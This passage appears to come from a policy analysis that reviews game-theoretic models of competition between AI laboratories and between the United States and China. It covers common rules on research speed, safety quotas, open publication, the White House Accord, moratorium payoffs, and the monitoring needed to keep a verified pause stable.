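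| Two laboratories race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five laboratories race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The common rule in the third row is the single research share that would maximise the laboratories' combined payoff. It leaves out everyone else's losses, both from a catastrophe and from waiting for better AI. Even so, it nearly stops capability research at first. The takeoff eventually finishes because computing power keeps growing. By month 69 it is almost 2,900 times its starting level, so 0.06 percent of it is more than a laboratory's entire stock at the start. That result would not hold under an agreement that also capped the supply of chips, and it requires safety research to keep reducing the hazard at the same rate for almost six years.

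The laboratories themselves do far better under the common rule than under racing. Multiplying the chance of survival by the discount for delay gives 0.24 of the industry's full value under racing and 0.79 under the rule. With both timetables held fixed, racing would do as well only if delay reduced that value by about 2.6 percent a month, ten times Gan's figure. A rule that could add no more than a year would remove 28 percentage points of risk, compared with 69 for the unrestricted rule, which matters for proposals to gain one or two extra years.

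Gan also tries to separate two motives for haste: competition for the prize and indifference to the hazard that falls on others. Removing competition first eliminates 91 percent of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it after indifference eliminates only 39 percent, for an average of 65 percent. The order matters because the motives multiply each other. A laboratory that counts only a third of the hazard it creates gives every private advantage of speed three times as much weight relative to that hazard.

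### Safety quotas, lone restraint and open source

In Gan's model, requiring more safety research reduces risk much less without a common rule on speed, though a government might find the research requirement easier to impose. In one calculation, every laboratory must devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety, five times the baseline share. The laboratories put all the rest into capability research, leaving nothing for customers, and the probability of catastrophe falls only to 53.6 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, it is 4.1 percent. The laboratories also offset part of the gain when safety research becomes more productive. A 25 percent increase in productivity would lower the risk from 75 to 63 percent if no laboratory changed speed, but they accelerate and it falls only to 66 percent.

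One laboratory's restraint does not achieve much either. If one laboratory cuts its research to the 0.06 percent that the common rule would set, its two rivals cut theirs from 50 percent to 35 percent. The industry's risk falls to 57 percent, and this fall is about 27 percent of the reduction that the common rule would achieve. A voluntary promise by all three to keep to 0.06 percent would not last, because each would gain by speeding up again. Rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down if the prize is large compared with the value of the ordinary business, and by speeding up if it is small. Gan's baseline lies exactly on the boundary between these two cases.

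The most surprising result is that open source would slow the three laboratories to the pace of the common rule without anyone forcing them. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, all three would work from the same frontier and none could get ahead. Each one's research would also add to a danger they all shared equally, in the same proportion as it brought the benefits forward. Gan treats this as an ideal case. Even a short delay in publishing restores some of the head start, laboratories can keep research private, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish. The model also covers only the danger that an AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. It leaves out the risk that publishing powerful methods could help people who want to do harm.

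### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for four layers of control at each company: internal monitoring of what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described the text as a single page that refers only vaguely to future laws. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks treated the work as finished.

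Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, noted that the White House announced no means of enforcement. The accord remains nonbinding. On December 3, however, the administration's AI task force and company leaders set deadlines for four of its goals, including an end-of-month deadline for hiring external auditors, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

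Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because it has no terms on speed. Each laboratory can still choose its research share and gains as much as before from arriving early. Deadlines for hiring auditors do not change that, and neither would a law that made the four layers compulsory. Audits could still lower the risk by making companies do more or better safety research, but the gains would be limited in the same way as those from the 25 percent quota. The model cannot represent the possibility that an auditor finds something alarming and the board delays a system because of it. The value of the accord may depend largely on how often that happens.

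### Where the calibration fails

Much of what looks like output in Gan's first scenario is input. Gan assumes that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research, and then chooses the strength of the competition so that half is what they prefer. For some values of the other inputs, no strength of competition produces that choice:

| Input | Baseline | Calibration fails if the input is |
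|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe probability at full speed | 75% | below about 11.8% |
| Length of takeoff at full speed | 18 months | below about 13 months |
| Catastrophe probability after a 12-month pause | 40% | above about 49% |
| State hazard's share of the danger at full speed | 50% | above about 79% |

These limits are close to informed estimates. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers that give median catastrophe probabilities of 5 to 10 percent, and argues that the probability for a full-speed takeoff should be higher than estimates that cover every possible future. The limit on length is harder to dismiss, because the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for the same stage of development range from 9 to 18 months.

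The race can continue even when the calibration fails. Below 11.8 percent, the laboratories would spend more than half their computing power on research even without a prize to compete for. With a 12-month takeoff and the original strength of competition, they would spend 95 percent. A short takeoff concentrates the same danger in fewer months, so hurrying through it reduces exposure to it by more.

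The finding that a common rule reduces risk is more robust than the estimate of how much. If the probability of disaster at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, a reduction of 21 points instead of 69. By Gan's formula for arrival dates, the takeoff would then last about 48 months under the rule, and the break-even cost of delay falls from 2.6 to about 0.8 percent a month. Competition for the prize also explains less of the gap, 44 percent on average. Gan reports that the safety gained from a month's delay at the racing speed is proportional to the cumulative hazard. This implies that if the full-speed probability were below about 4 percent, the gain would be smaller than the laboratories' own cost of waiting, and even a perfectly united industry would have no reason to slow down.

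The risk from racing also depends on other inputs. With the strength of competition held fixed, halving the prize's share of the industry's value lowers the risk to 48.7 percent. If safety research is a quarter less productive, the risk rises to 89 percent. Assuming a 36-month takeoff, with the competition refitted, makes little difference. The common rule lengthens the takeoff to 84 months and lowers the risk to 4 percent.

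### Does restraint need an outside rule?

The two papers disagree mainly because they allow companies different moves. Gan's laboratories choose one research share for the whole takeoff, so none can punish a rival for speeding up. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond at any moment, and the threat of a renewed race can deter both from speeding up. Gan acknowledges that visible leads and changing strategies could alter the results. In Gan's baseline, each laboratory would be more than three times better off under the common rule than in the race, so the threat of returning to the race could be effective. But Gan's race ends, while Fudenberg and Koh's continues forever. As Gan's laboratories approach the finish, the threat loses its force because little racing remains.

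Neither paper supports relying on companies' goodwill. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle region, companies need to see each other's progress quickly and expect rivals to return their restraint, and an agreement on disclosure might be enough. When the hazard is low relative to profits, even perfect disclosure would not slow companies down, and only an imposed limit would.

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Some of the logic does apply, because two states also share the danger of a disaster, each bears only part of the hazard it creates, and a secret programme gives either one time to build a lead. But the payoffs are different. A government should care about its citizens' lives as well as its companies' profits, which favours restraint, while the threat to its security if it loses the race discourages it.

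Between companies and countries, the remedies differ more than the motives. A government can impose a common rule on its own laboratories and send evaluators into their offices. No authority can do the same to the United States and China, so an agreement between them has to depend on what each can observe and how it can respond, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Open publication is also less attractive to a state that hopes to keep a lead. Gan's common rule covers only domestic laboratories, but a separate paper by Gan examines verified restraint between two countries.

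## When a mutual moratorium serves a state's own interest

A moratorium on superintelligence between the United States and China would last only if each did better by keeping it than by breaking it. Game theorists test this with a payoff table in which each state either races or holds back. Each state has a payoff for each of four outcomes: both hold back, it races alone, both race, or only its rival races.

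### Four payoffs and four games

The order of the payoffs decides which game the states are playing:

- In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race.
- In a stag hunt, or trust dilemma, each state does best by copying its rival, and both like mutual restraint best.
- In chicken, each state does best by doing the opposite of its rival.
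- Restraint dominates when each state does better by holding back whatever its rival does.

People who favour racing usually describe a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start from that description and revise it in three steps. They ask readers to look only at the order of the numbers:

| View of the race | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
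|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing is more dangerous than its advocates think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation also reduces the risks | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The second row adds danger, but the game is still a prisoner's dilemma because racing still has the higher payoff whatever the other state does. Only the last row is a stag hunt, so the conclusion depends on how much better mutual restraint becomes once states cooperate. A lone racer can also lose control of its AI, and lowering the payoff from racing alone to reflect this would have produced a stag hunt sooner.

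In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept two premises of those who favour racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and know this. They argue that a rival would then have strong reason to steal the project's work or attack its data centres before it finished. An AI able to overpower the strongest armies would also be ruinous if its makers lost control of it, and the sudden leap needed to gain such an advantage would leave them little time to learn how to control it. Even if they succeeded, a handful of people would hold overwhelming power over their own country, so an American project might destroy the democracy it was meant to defend. They therefore model the choice as a stag hunt, in which each state does best to hold back if the other does too, with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing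 alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone.

How much trust a stag hunt requires depends on the size of the payoffs, not just their order. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, then with Katzke and Futerman's numbers, restraint is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so restraint is better if p is above 11 percent. With Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's last row, p must be above 33 percent. If mutual restraint in that row were worth 3.1 instead of 5, the game would still be a stag hunt, but p would have to be above 91 percent. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still support an agreement, but this is true only if mutual restraint is worth much more than racing alone, as it is in their example, where the values are 10 and 2.

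### The cost at which a moratorium holds

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) derive the payoffs from a formula instead of choosing them directly. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe, which could range from the collapse of civilisation to extinction, lowers each state's payoff by C. The risk of catastrophe is 15 percent if the winner raced and zero if it paused.

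Racing also raises a state's chance of winning. How much depends on σ, which stands for uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. When σ is small, a slight edge nearly guarantees victory. If the rival pauses, a state does better to pause too when

**C ≥ Wq(1 − e^(−B)) / r − 1**

where q is its chance of losing if both make the same choice, r is the risk from racing and B is r/σ. If the rival races, the state does better to pause when

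**C ≥ (1 − r)Wq(e^B − 1) / r − 1**

Suppose the two states are level, W is 1 and σ is 0.1. A state that races against a pausing rival raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent, a gain of 0.318. It also creates a 12.3 percent probability of catastrophe (15 percent of 82 percent), in which it would lose C as well as the victory. The gain and the expected loss are equal when 0.123 × (1 + C) = 0.318, so the threshold for C is about 1.6.

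Pausing alone is much harder to justify. Against a racing rival, it lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 15 to 12.3 percent, because the reckless rival usually wins, and it cuts the state's own chance of winning from 50 to 18 percent. It pays only if C is above 8.9. Three values of C therefore produce three different games:

| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Both pause | Race alone | Both race | Pause alone | Game |
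|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.03 | −0.19 | Stag hunt |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 | Restraint dominates |

Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners buys a less certain advantage.

When the states are unequal, a mutual pause depends on the weaker one, which needs a higher C before it will pause. Suppose the leader would win 82 percent of the time if both states made the same choice. The leader would be willing to pause at any value of C if the follower did too, but the follower would pause only if C were above 3.2. When C is between 2.6 and 3.2, the leader pauses even though the follower races, an outcome that Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". They associate the all-out race with near-parity, but under their formulas a mutual pause requires the lowest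 C when the states are exactly equal.

### Racing into an expected loss

In that model, a costlier catastrophe makes restraint more attractive. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that once a race is under way the cost of catastrophe has no effect on it at all. Two states are close to deploying a powerful AI. The first to deploy pays a cost I and, if the AI is safe, wins a prize V. The AI is safe with probability π, and otherwise both states lose D. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

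**First: πV − (1 − π)D − I**

**Second: −(1 − π)D**

The term containing D is the same in both lines, so a state comparing them can ignore it and will want to go first whenever πV exceeds I.

Suppose π is 0.8, D is 500 and I is 10. Going first is better than going second if the prize is worth more than 12.5, but it has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than 137.5. Tan calls the range between those values the "suicide region". With a prize of 100, a state expects to lose 30 by deploying and 100 by letting its rival deploy, so it deploys. A worse catastrophe makes the region larger. Doubling D to 1,000, for example, raises the upper limit to 262.5 and leaves the lower limit at 12.5.

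The result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy if the state does not. If neither deployed, both would get 0, which is better than losing 30. Tan contrasts the model with Abraham, Kavner and Moon's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, in which states choose before the race begins and restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the first mover's advantage.

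Tan doubts that voluntary pauses would work, because they do not change the payoffs, and suggests sharing the prize instead. In the example, promising the loser 48 percent of the prize would remove the incentive to deploy before the two states could jointly expect to gain. But an agreement can also work by changing what each state expects its rival to do. A state in the suicide region would gladly accept a moratorium it trusted, but such a moratorium is hard to find and gets harder to find as deployment approaches.

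### If defeat is nearly as bad as extinction

A state can accept that AI is dangerous and still have a case for racing. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote a warning that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed intolerable, in the spirit of the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Katzke and Futerman oppose racing but give an example in which it is rational. In their example, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control, and that if it abstains, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it. Because the United States regards Chinese dominance as no better than extinction, it decides to build.

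Assuming a Chinese project would carry the same 10 percent risk, and leaving aside the benefits of winning, abstaining is the worse choice only if Chinese dominance would be at least 44 percent as bad as extinction. Someone who expects that dominance to bring lasting totalitarian rule could easily rate it worse than that.

Roussel and colleagues' thresholds can be restated in the same way. Measured down from a safe win, defeat costs W and catastrophe costs 1 + C, and only the ratio between them matters. Their formulas give these break-even values:

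| Inputs | Moratorium is stable if defeat is less than this share as bad as catastrophe | Pausing pays even against a racing rival if the share is below |
|---|---|---|
| Level states, 15% risk, σ = 0.1 | 39% | 10% |
| σ = 0.2 | 57% | 32% |
| 5% risk, same gain in speed | 13% | 3% |
| 30% risk, same gain in speed | 77% | 25% |
| Follower with an 18% chance of winning | 24% | 6% |

The result depends most on the risk from racing, which Roussel and colleagues set at 15 percent by judgement. They chose a figure between survey medians of about 5 percent for extinction and a 31 percent estimate for bad or extremely bad outcomes. A government that puts the risk at 5 percent and thinks cutting corners would help it win is better off breaking the moratorium, unless it would find defeat fairly tolerable.

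But this moratorium only postpones the contest. Somebody still builds superintelligence in the end, safely, and two level states that pause have even odds of losing. An agreement that stopped either side from winning would be worth more to a state that dreads defeat. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a study of tamper-resistant controls on AI chips, model an agreement of that kind. They give the existing balance of power a value of 1, victory a value of U, and both defeat and catastrophe a value of 0. Cheating fails to pay as long as

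**U × (1 − probability of catastrophe) × (cheat's chance of winning) < 1**

An agreement can hold even when defeat is as bad as extinction, because a state that cheats starts a race it might lose. In that case, with U at 1.5 and a 10 percent probability of catastrophe, a state would cheat only if it had at least a 74 percent chance of winning. An agreement can also hold between Roussel and colleagues' evenly matched states. If defeat is as bad as catastrophe, a state values racing alone at 0.69 and a postponed contest at 0.50, so it races. It would hold back if the agreement instead preserved a balance of power that it valued at 70 percent of victory.

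Aarne and Petrie's result is sensitive to U. They chose 1.5 as a compromise between states that care only about keeping what they have, for which U is close to 1, and states that value territory and resources in proportion to their size, for which U could be from 2 to 10. If U is above 2.2, cheating is worthwhile with only an even chance of winning, so even instant detection might not deter it. They also concede that states would probably rather lose to other people than be destroyed by AI, which makes cheating somewhat more tempting because losing the resulting race would be less terrible.

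Another argument for racing is that the leader can use its lead to improve safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the United States could use part of a healthy lead to work on alignment and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. This fits the finding in earlier race models that a wide lead makes the leader careful. Rendall and colleagues object that the plan works only if China doesn't attack as the lead grows and the US government actually uses the lead for safety.

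The arguments so far also depend on whether the rival is racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say whether a state should race against an opponent certain to race no matter what. They think no such opponent exists and that racing could create one. Rendall and colleagues find that China has not obviously been trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, at least in public, and see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Roussel and colleagues, however, report that the head of Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and a Chinese planner could reasonably conclude that a race is under way.

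### Whether states see the same danger

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' perceived cost of losing control of AI is rising, which would bring a moratorium closer. They cite a 2023 open letter in which more than 30,000 people called for a six-month pause, and a statement that year in which leading researchers and company heads ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In polls, 43 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction, and 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe. President Biden then signed an executive order on AI safety, 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on catastrophic risks, and several states founded AI safety institutes.

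This shows that concern spread, but it is weak evidence about C. People can worry more because they think a catastrophe is more likely, without changing their view of how bad it would be compared with defeat. Most of the evidence is from 2023 and 2024, and the polls don't measure the views of Chinese leaders. Policy has moved the other way since then. Rendall and colleagues note that in early 2025 the US government set out to dismiss most of its employees working on AI, including those working on safety.

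Concern also has to rise in both states, because the less worried one can end the moratorium for both. Roussel and colleagues give the two states the same C and the same risk, and leave differing beliefs to future work. Suppose both states think defeat is 30 percent as bad as catastrophe, but one puts the risk from racing at 15 percent and the other at 5 percent. By the break-even values above, the first would keep a moratorium and the second would break it. The first would then race too, because its rival was racing.

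Tan describes an even more harmful disagreement, in which each state thinks its own engineers are more careful. Suppose a state in the earlier example believes its AI would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7. Going first then has an extra value of 0.1 × 500, or 50, because it prevents the more dangerous deployment. That exceeds the cost of 10, so the state would deploy even if the prize were worthless. This extra value rises with the expected severity of a catastrophe, so growing alarm would speed up a race between two such states unless they could stop each other from deploying at all.

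## A verified US–China pause and how long it can hold

The games in the last section treat a moratorium as a single choice, but a pause that lasts for years could be worth keeping at first and worth breaking later. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how this might happen when two countries pause together. The leader starts six months ahead of the follower, and either might attempt a breakout, a secret advance during the pause. The response window is the time the other country has to act before the breakout becomes decisive. In Gan's main example, the time the follower needs to catch up shrinks even if both countries comply. After month 18.9, enough monitoring to deter a breakout would cost each country more than it gains from the agreement. Plan A calls for a five-year pause, which would extend well past that point.

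### How long a halted leader stays ahead

The follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader's discoveries, which Gan calls diffusion. Copying closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it slows down as the gap narrows and less remains to copy. Suppose the gap is 100 units and the follower advances 16.7 units a month, 13.3 of them by copying and 3.4 through its own research. At that speed it would cover the gap in six months. But if the leader halts, copying adds fewer than 7 units a month once half the gap has closed, and almost nothing near the end. The follower therefore takes twelve months to catch up. In general, the catch-up time is

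**(1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)**

where G is the gap when the leader halts, δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month (here 0.133) and a is the monthly progress from the follower's own research.

In Gan's full model, the follower's own research also speeds up as its systems improve and its computing power grows. Copying must then supply 81 percent of the follower's initial progress for the model to produce both a six-month lag and a twelve-month catch-up time.

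The six-month lag is close to existing measurements. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. The catch-up time is more speculative, since no leader has halted. Gan takes the estimate from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which estimates a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about a year. If copying supplies about 80 percent of the follower's progress, a halted leader stays ahead for roughly twice its original lead, so a four-month lead would last only about eight months.

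### When one country slows alone

The leader could pause for those twelve months without any agreement. How much safer this would make the world depends on when the danger ends, and Gan calls assumptions about this closure rules. In Gan's main version, the danger ends for both countries as soon as one of them completes the takeoff, for instance because the winner might use its AI to neutralise the other country's dangerous systems. In the alternative version, each country's systems remain dangerous until that country completes its own takeoff.

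The following figures are the chances that either country's AI causes a catastrophe. They are based on Gan's usual 75 percent risk at full speed, with the follower gaining safety knowledge half as fast as a leader at full speed.

| Policy | Danger ends when the first country finishes | Each country's danger lasts until it finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader pauses for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
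| Leader gives 5% of its computing power to capability research and 25% to safety | 41% | 86% |
| Leader keeps its monthly risk below a ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Leader uses only older models for AI research | 87% | 97% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

Two of the rules for the leader raise global risk in the main version when the follower is racing. Without a follower, the risk ceiling would lower the leader's own risk from 75 to 65 percent, and the older-models rule would lower it to 68 percent. But both rules slow the leader mainly near the end of the takeoff, when AI is most dangerous, which lets the follower catch up while knowing much less about safety. Under the ceiling, the follower's systems account for 47 percentage points of the global risk, compared with 13 in the race. A fixed limit on capability research spreads the delay over the whole takeoff and avoids much of this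 problem.

The AI Futures Project favours a risk ceiling partly because it slows development in its later stages, when more capable AI could help most with safety research. But the group would relax its ceiling if China sped up, while Gan's ceiling stays fixed. Gan's result therefore counts more against an inflexible ceiling than against the one the group proposes.

The best common rule for domestic laboratories also changes if a foreign follower is racing. Gan found that a 0.06 percent research share was best for three laboratories, but with the follower racing, the leader would lose its lead after 13.6 months at that share. If safety spending stays at its usual 5 percent, the best constant research share that keeps the lead is 2.5 percent, and the global risk is 57 percent.

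Better security would let the leader pause for longer. Halving the rate of copying would lengthen the follower's catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. If the leader used the extra time to extend its pause, global risk would fall from 29 to 18 percent. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, as chip restrictions might do, would lower the risk only to 24 percent. Gan does not subtract the cost of either policy.

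### What a joint pause adds

In the main version, a 12-month joint pause lowers the probability of catastrophe from 80 to 27 percent. If the leader paused alone for the same period, the probability would fall to 29 percent, only two percentage points higher than under the agreement. However, the leader's rival would have caught up by the end of that year, which few governments would accept.

The larger advantage of a joint pause is that it can last longer. If both countries comply, the risk falls to 7 percent after 24 months, 2.3 percent after 36 and 1.5 percent after 48. The fourth year lowers the risk by only about 0.8 percentage points. Under the general formula, that year is worthwhile only if the loss from a year's delay is less than about 0.8 percent of the loss from a catastrophe.

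These gains are much smaller if each country's danger lasts until its own takeoff is complete. A 24-month joint pause then lowers the risk from 99 to 79 percent, because the follower still has to complete a dangerous takeoff with less safety knowledge. Sharing that knowledge can lower the risk more than the pause does. Under the same assumption, a one-year pause by the leader alone leaves a 94 percent risk, but this falls to 47 percent if the follower also adopts half of what the leader learns about safety.

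The estimates also depend on how much protection safety research provides. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, notes that nobody has measured that protection in terms of hazard. A slower takeoff also weakens the effect of a pause. If the full-speed takeoff lasted 36 months instead of 18, a 24-month joint pause would leave a 26 percent risk even in the main version.

### Four payoffs

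Gan assigns both countries the same values to test whether they would keep such a pause. Surviving is worth 1, and full strategic control is worth another 4. If both pause or both develop AI, they expect to share control equally. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. The probability of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if only one develops AI and 40 percent if both do.

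| Outcome for a country | Expected value before costs | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) = 2.7 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It breaks out and meets no response | 0.8 × (1 + 4) = 4.0 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) = 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, the pause is a prisoner's dilemma. Monitoring can change that because a country that discovers a breakout in time will restart its own development. Its threat to do so is credible because, once it knows its rival is advancing, it gets a payoff of 1.0 from racing and only 0.6 from continuing to wait.

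### How much monitoring is enough, and how much is too much

Suppose monitoring has probability q of exposing a breakout within the response window. A country that cheats gets 1.0 if its rival finds out in time and 3.2 if not, while a country that complies gets 2.5. Cheating stops paying when

**q × 1.0 + (1 − q) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5**

which requires q to be at least 0.7/2.2, or 32 percent. Deterrence therefore does not need reliable detection. But a country that cheated anyway would have a 68 percent chance of succeeding, which could alarm a government that doubts its rival's judgement or the accuracy of these payoffs.

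Gan measures monitoring by m, the average number of findings a month that it would produce during a continuing breakout. The chance of at least one finding within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). To make that chance high enough for deterrence,

**m ≥ ln[(breakout − race) / (cooperation − race)] / w = 0.383 / w**

With a 12-month window, m must be at least 0.032, or about one finding every 31 months on average.

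Each country also has to prefer paying for the monitoring to racing without an agreement. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than a race, and each unit of m costs a country 27, so

**m ≤ (cooperation − race) / cost per unit = 1.5 / 27 = 0.0556**

The two limits meet when the response window is 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If the window is shorter, the monitoring needed for deterrence costs more than the countries will pay. A longer window makes the agreement possible but not certain, because both countries will race if each expects the other to cheat.

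The limit on spending also keeps the countries from making detection much more reliable. At the start of the pause, the most monitoring they would accept gives a 49 percent chance of exposing a breakout in time. Raising that chance to 90 percent would cost each country 5.2, more than three times its gain from the agreement. Both would accept the 90 percent standard only if monitoring cost less than a third as much.

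### Why time runs short

A pause freezes both countries' AI capability, but computing power keeps doubling every six months in Gan's model, so a secret programme that starts at month 24 has far more chips to work with than one that starts on the first day. Copying does not speed up in the same way, so the follower's catch-up time falls more slowly than its research speed rises, from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two.

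Inspection standards would therefore have to tighten. If the follower breaks out at month 12 and inspectors discover it ten months later, they would meet a one-year standard, but the follower would already have caught up. Catch-up time falls below the critical window of 6.89 months at month 18.9. By month 24, adequate monitoring would cost 1.8 and reduce the payoff from cooperation to 0.7, so both countries would prefer to race, for a payoff of 1.0.

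Measuring the lead does not reveal this change. Two countries could find the same gap in capability at every review and still have much less time than before to respond to cheating.

If the agreement also stopped computing power from growing, the catch-up time in this model would stay at 12 months. The agreement would then have to limit chip production or the installation of new chips, as well as ban capability research. The AI Futures Project calls a stockpile of unused computing power "dry tinder" that could cause a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed. Plan A includes a threat of mutual destruction of computing power to address this danger.

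### What moves the date

Gan changes one part of the main example at a time:

| Change | Month in which the agreement stops holding |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, the end of the period the game covers |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never holds |
| Restarting development takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting development takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
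| Copying supplies 41% of the follower's initial progress, not 81% | 2.5 |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader and copies nothing | It never holds |
| Countries are level, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| Countries are level, and a 6-month lead is decisive | It never holds |
| Leader expects 55% of control in a race, not 50% | 10.8 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
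| Game uses simulated risks, with 75% risk at full speed | Holds only from 6.1 to 10.4 |
| Game uses simulated risks, with 25% risk at full speed | 0.1 |
| Full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months | 19.1 |

The main example sets the monitoring cost at 27. The break-even cost at the start of the pause is 47, and above that the countries would never sign. If the monitoring cost is halved, the agreement holds until month 31.8 of the planned 36. By then, so little time remains that the leader would restart on schedule before a secret programme could catch up.

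Similarity between the countries has a large effect because a follower that relies on its own research does not slow down as it approaches the leader. A follower six months behind with equal computing power would catch up in 4.4 months. An agreement between such countries could begin only if the lead were at least 11.6 months, though a six-month lead would be enough if monitoring cost half as much.

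The main example assumes that the follower depends heavily on copying the leader's discoveries, and that its own research is only as productive as the leader's would be with 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power. If China's laboratories could do much more than that without American discoveries to copy, the less favourable rows of the table would better describe a US–China pause.

When the two countries are level, a breakout immediately puts the country that cheats ahead. Gan therefore asks how large a lead it needs for a decisive advantage. If a lead equivalent to the first six months of a full-speed takeoff is enough, there is too little time to respond from the start of the pause.

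Matching safety research delays the failure date by more than six months without slowing the follower's catch-up. In the simulation of a 36-month pause, it cuts the probability of catastrophe by about a third, from 2.3 to 1.6 percent. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10 percent risk in the game, which raises the payoff from cooperation to 2.6. This makes breaking out less attractive, and both countries will pay more for monitoring. The failure date moves later as long as checking the safety research adds less than 27 percent to the unit cost of monitoring.

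### Why high and low risk can both defeat the agreement

The risks of 10, 20 and 40 percent in the game are inputs that Gan chose, and they do not match the simulation, in which a race carries an 80 percent risk. At that risk, racing has a payoff of 0.2 × 3 − 0.8, or −0.2, while a country that keeps waiting still gets 0.6 if the other inputs stay the same. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into a game of chicken, in which a country that discovered a breakout would keep waiting. Its rival could foresee this, so no amount of monitoring would deter cheating.

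Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, which makes the threat to restart one more credible. When Gan uses the simulated risks, the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, but by month 10.4 the required monitoring has become too expensive. The threat can therefore sustain the agreement for only about four months, and something else would have to sustain it before that. With the other inputs kept at their values from the main example, the threat is credible only if the risk from a race is below 53 percent.

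Low risk causes a different problem, which is that the countries gain less by avoiding a race. When the full-speed risk is 25 percent, a race carries a 28 percent risk, which is low enough for the threat to be credible. If only the race risk in the main example changes to 28 percent, the gain from cooperation falls from 1.5 to 1.14 and the critical window lengthens to 11.3 months, so the agreement would last about two months. With the simulated risks, Gan finds that it lasts 0.1 months, or 5.3 months if monitoring costs half as much.

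Roussel and colleagues found that a more damaging catastrophe made a moratorium easier to keep, but in their model neither state has to punish the other after discovering a breach. Gan shows that greater danger can also weaken a moratorium if the punishment for breaking it is a return to the race. Punishing the violator without adding to the danger, for example by disabling its data centres, might avoid this problem, but Gan does not model this.

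### What counts as a decisive breakout

The game counts a follower's breakout as successful once the follower passes the frozen leader. This assumption is less secure than the catch-up calculation. In Gan's simulation, if the follower breaks out on the first day and the leader does nothing for 36 months, the follower overtakes the leader. But it then has nothing left to copy, and its own research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's speed, so the leader restarts on schedule and still completes the takeoff first, in month 39.6. If finishing first is what counts, the breakout has failed and the shrinking window matters little. The 18.9-month figure applies only if a country can exploit a temporary lead before either side finishes.

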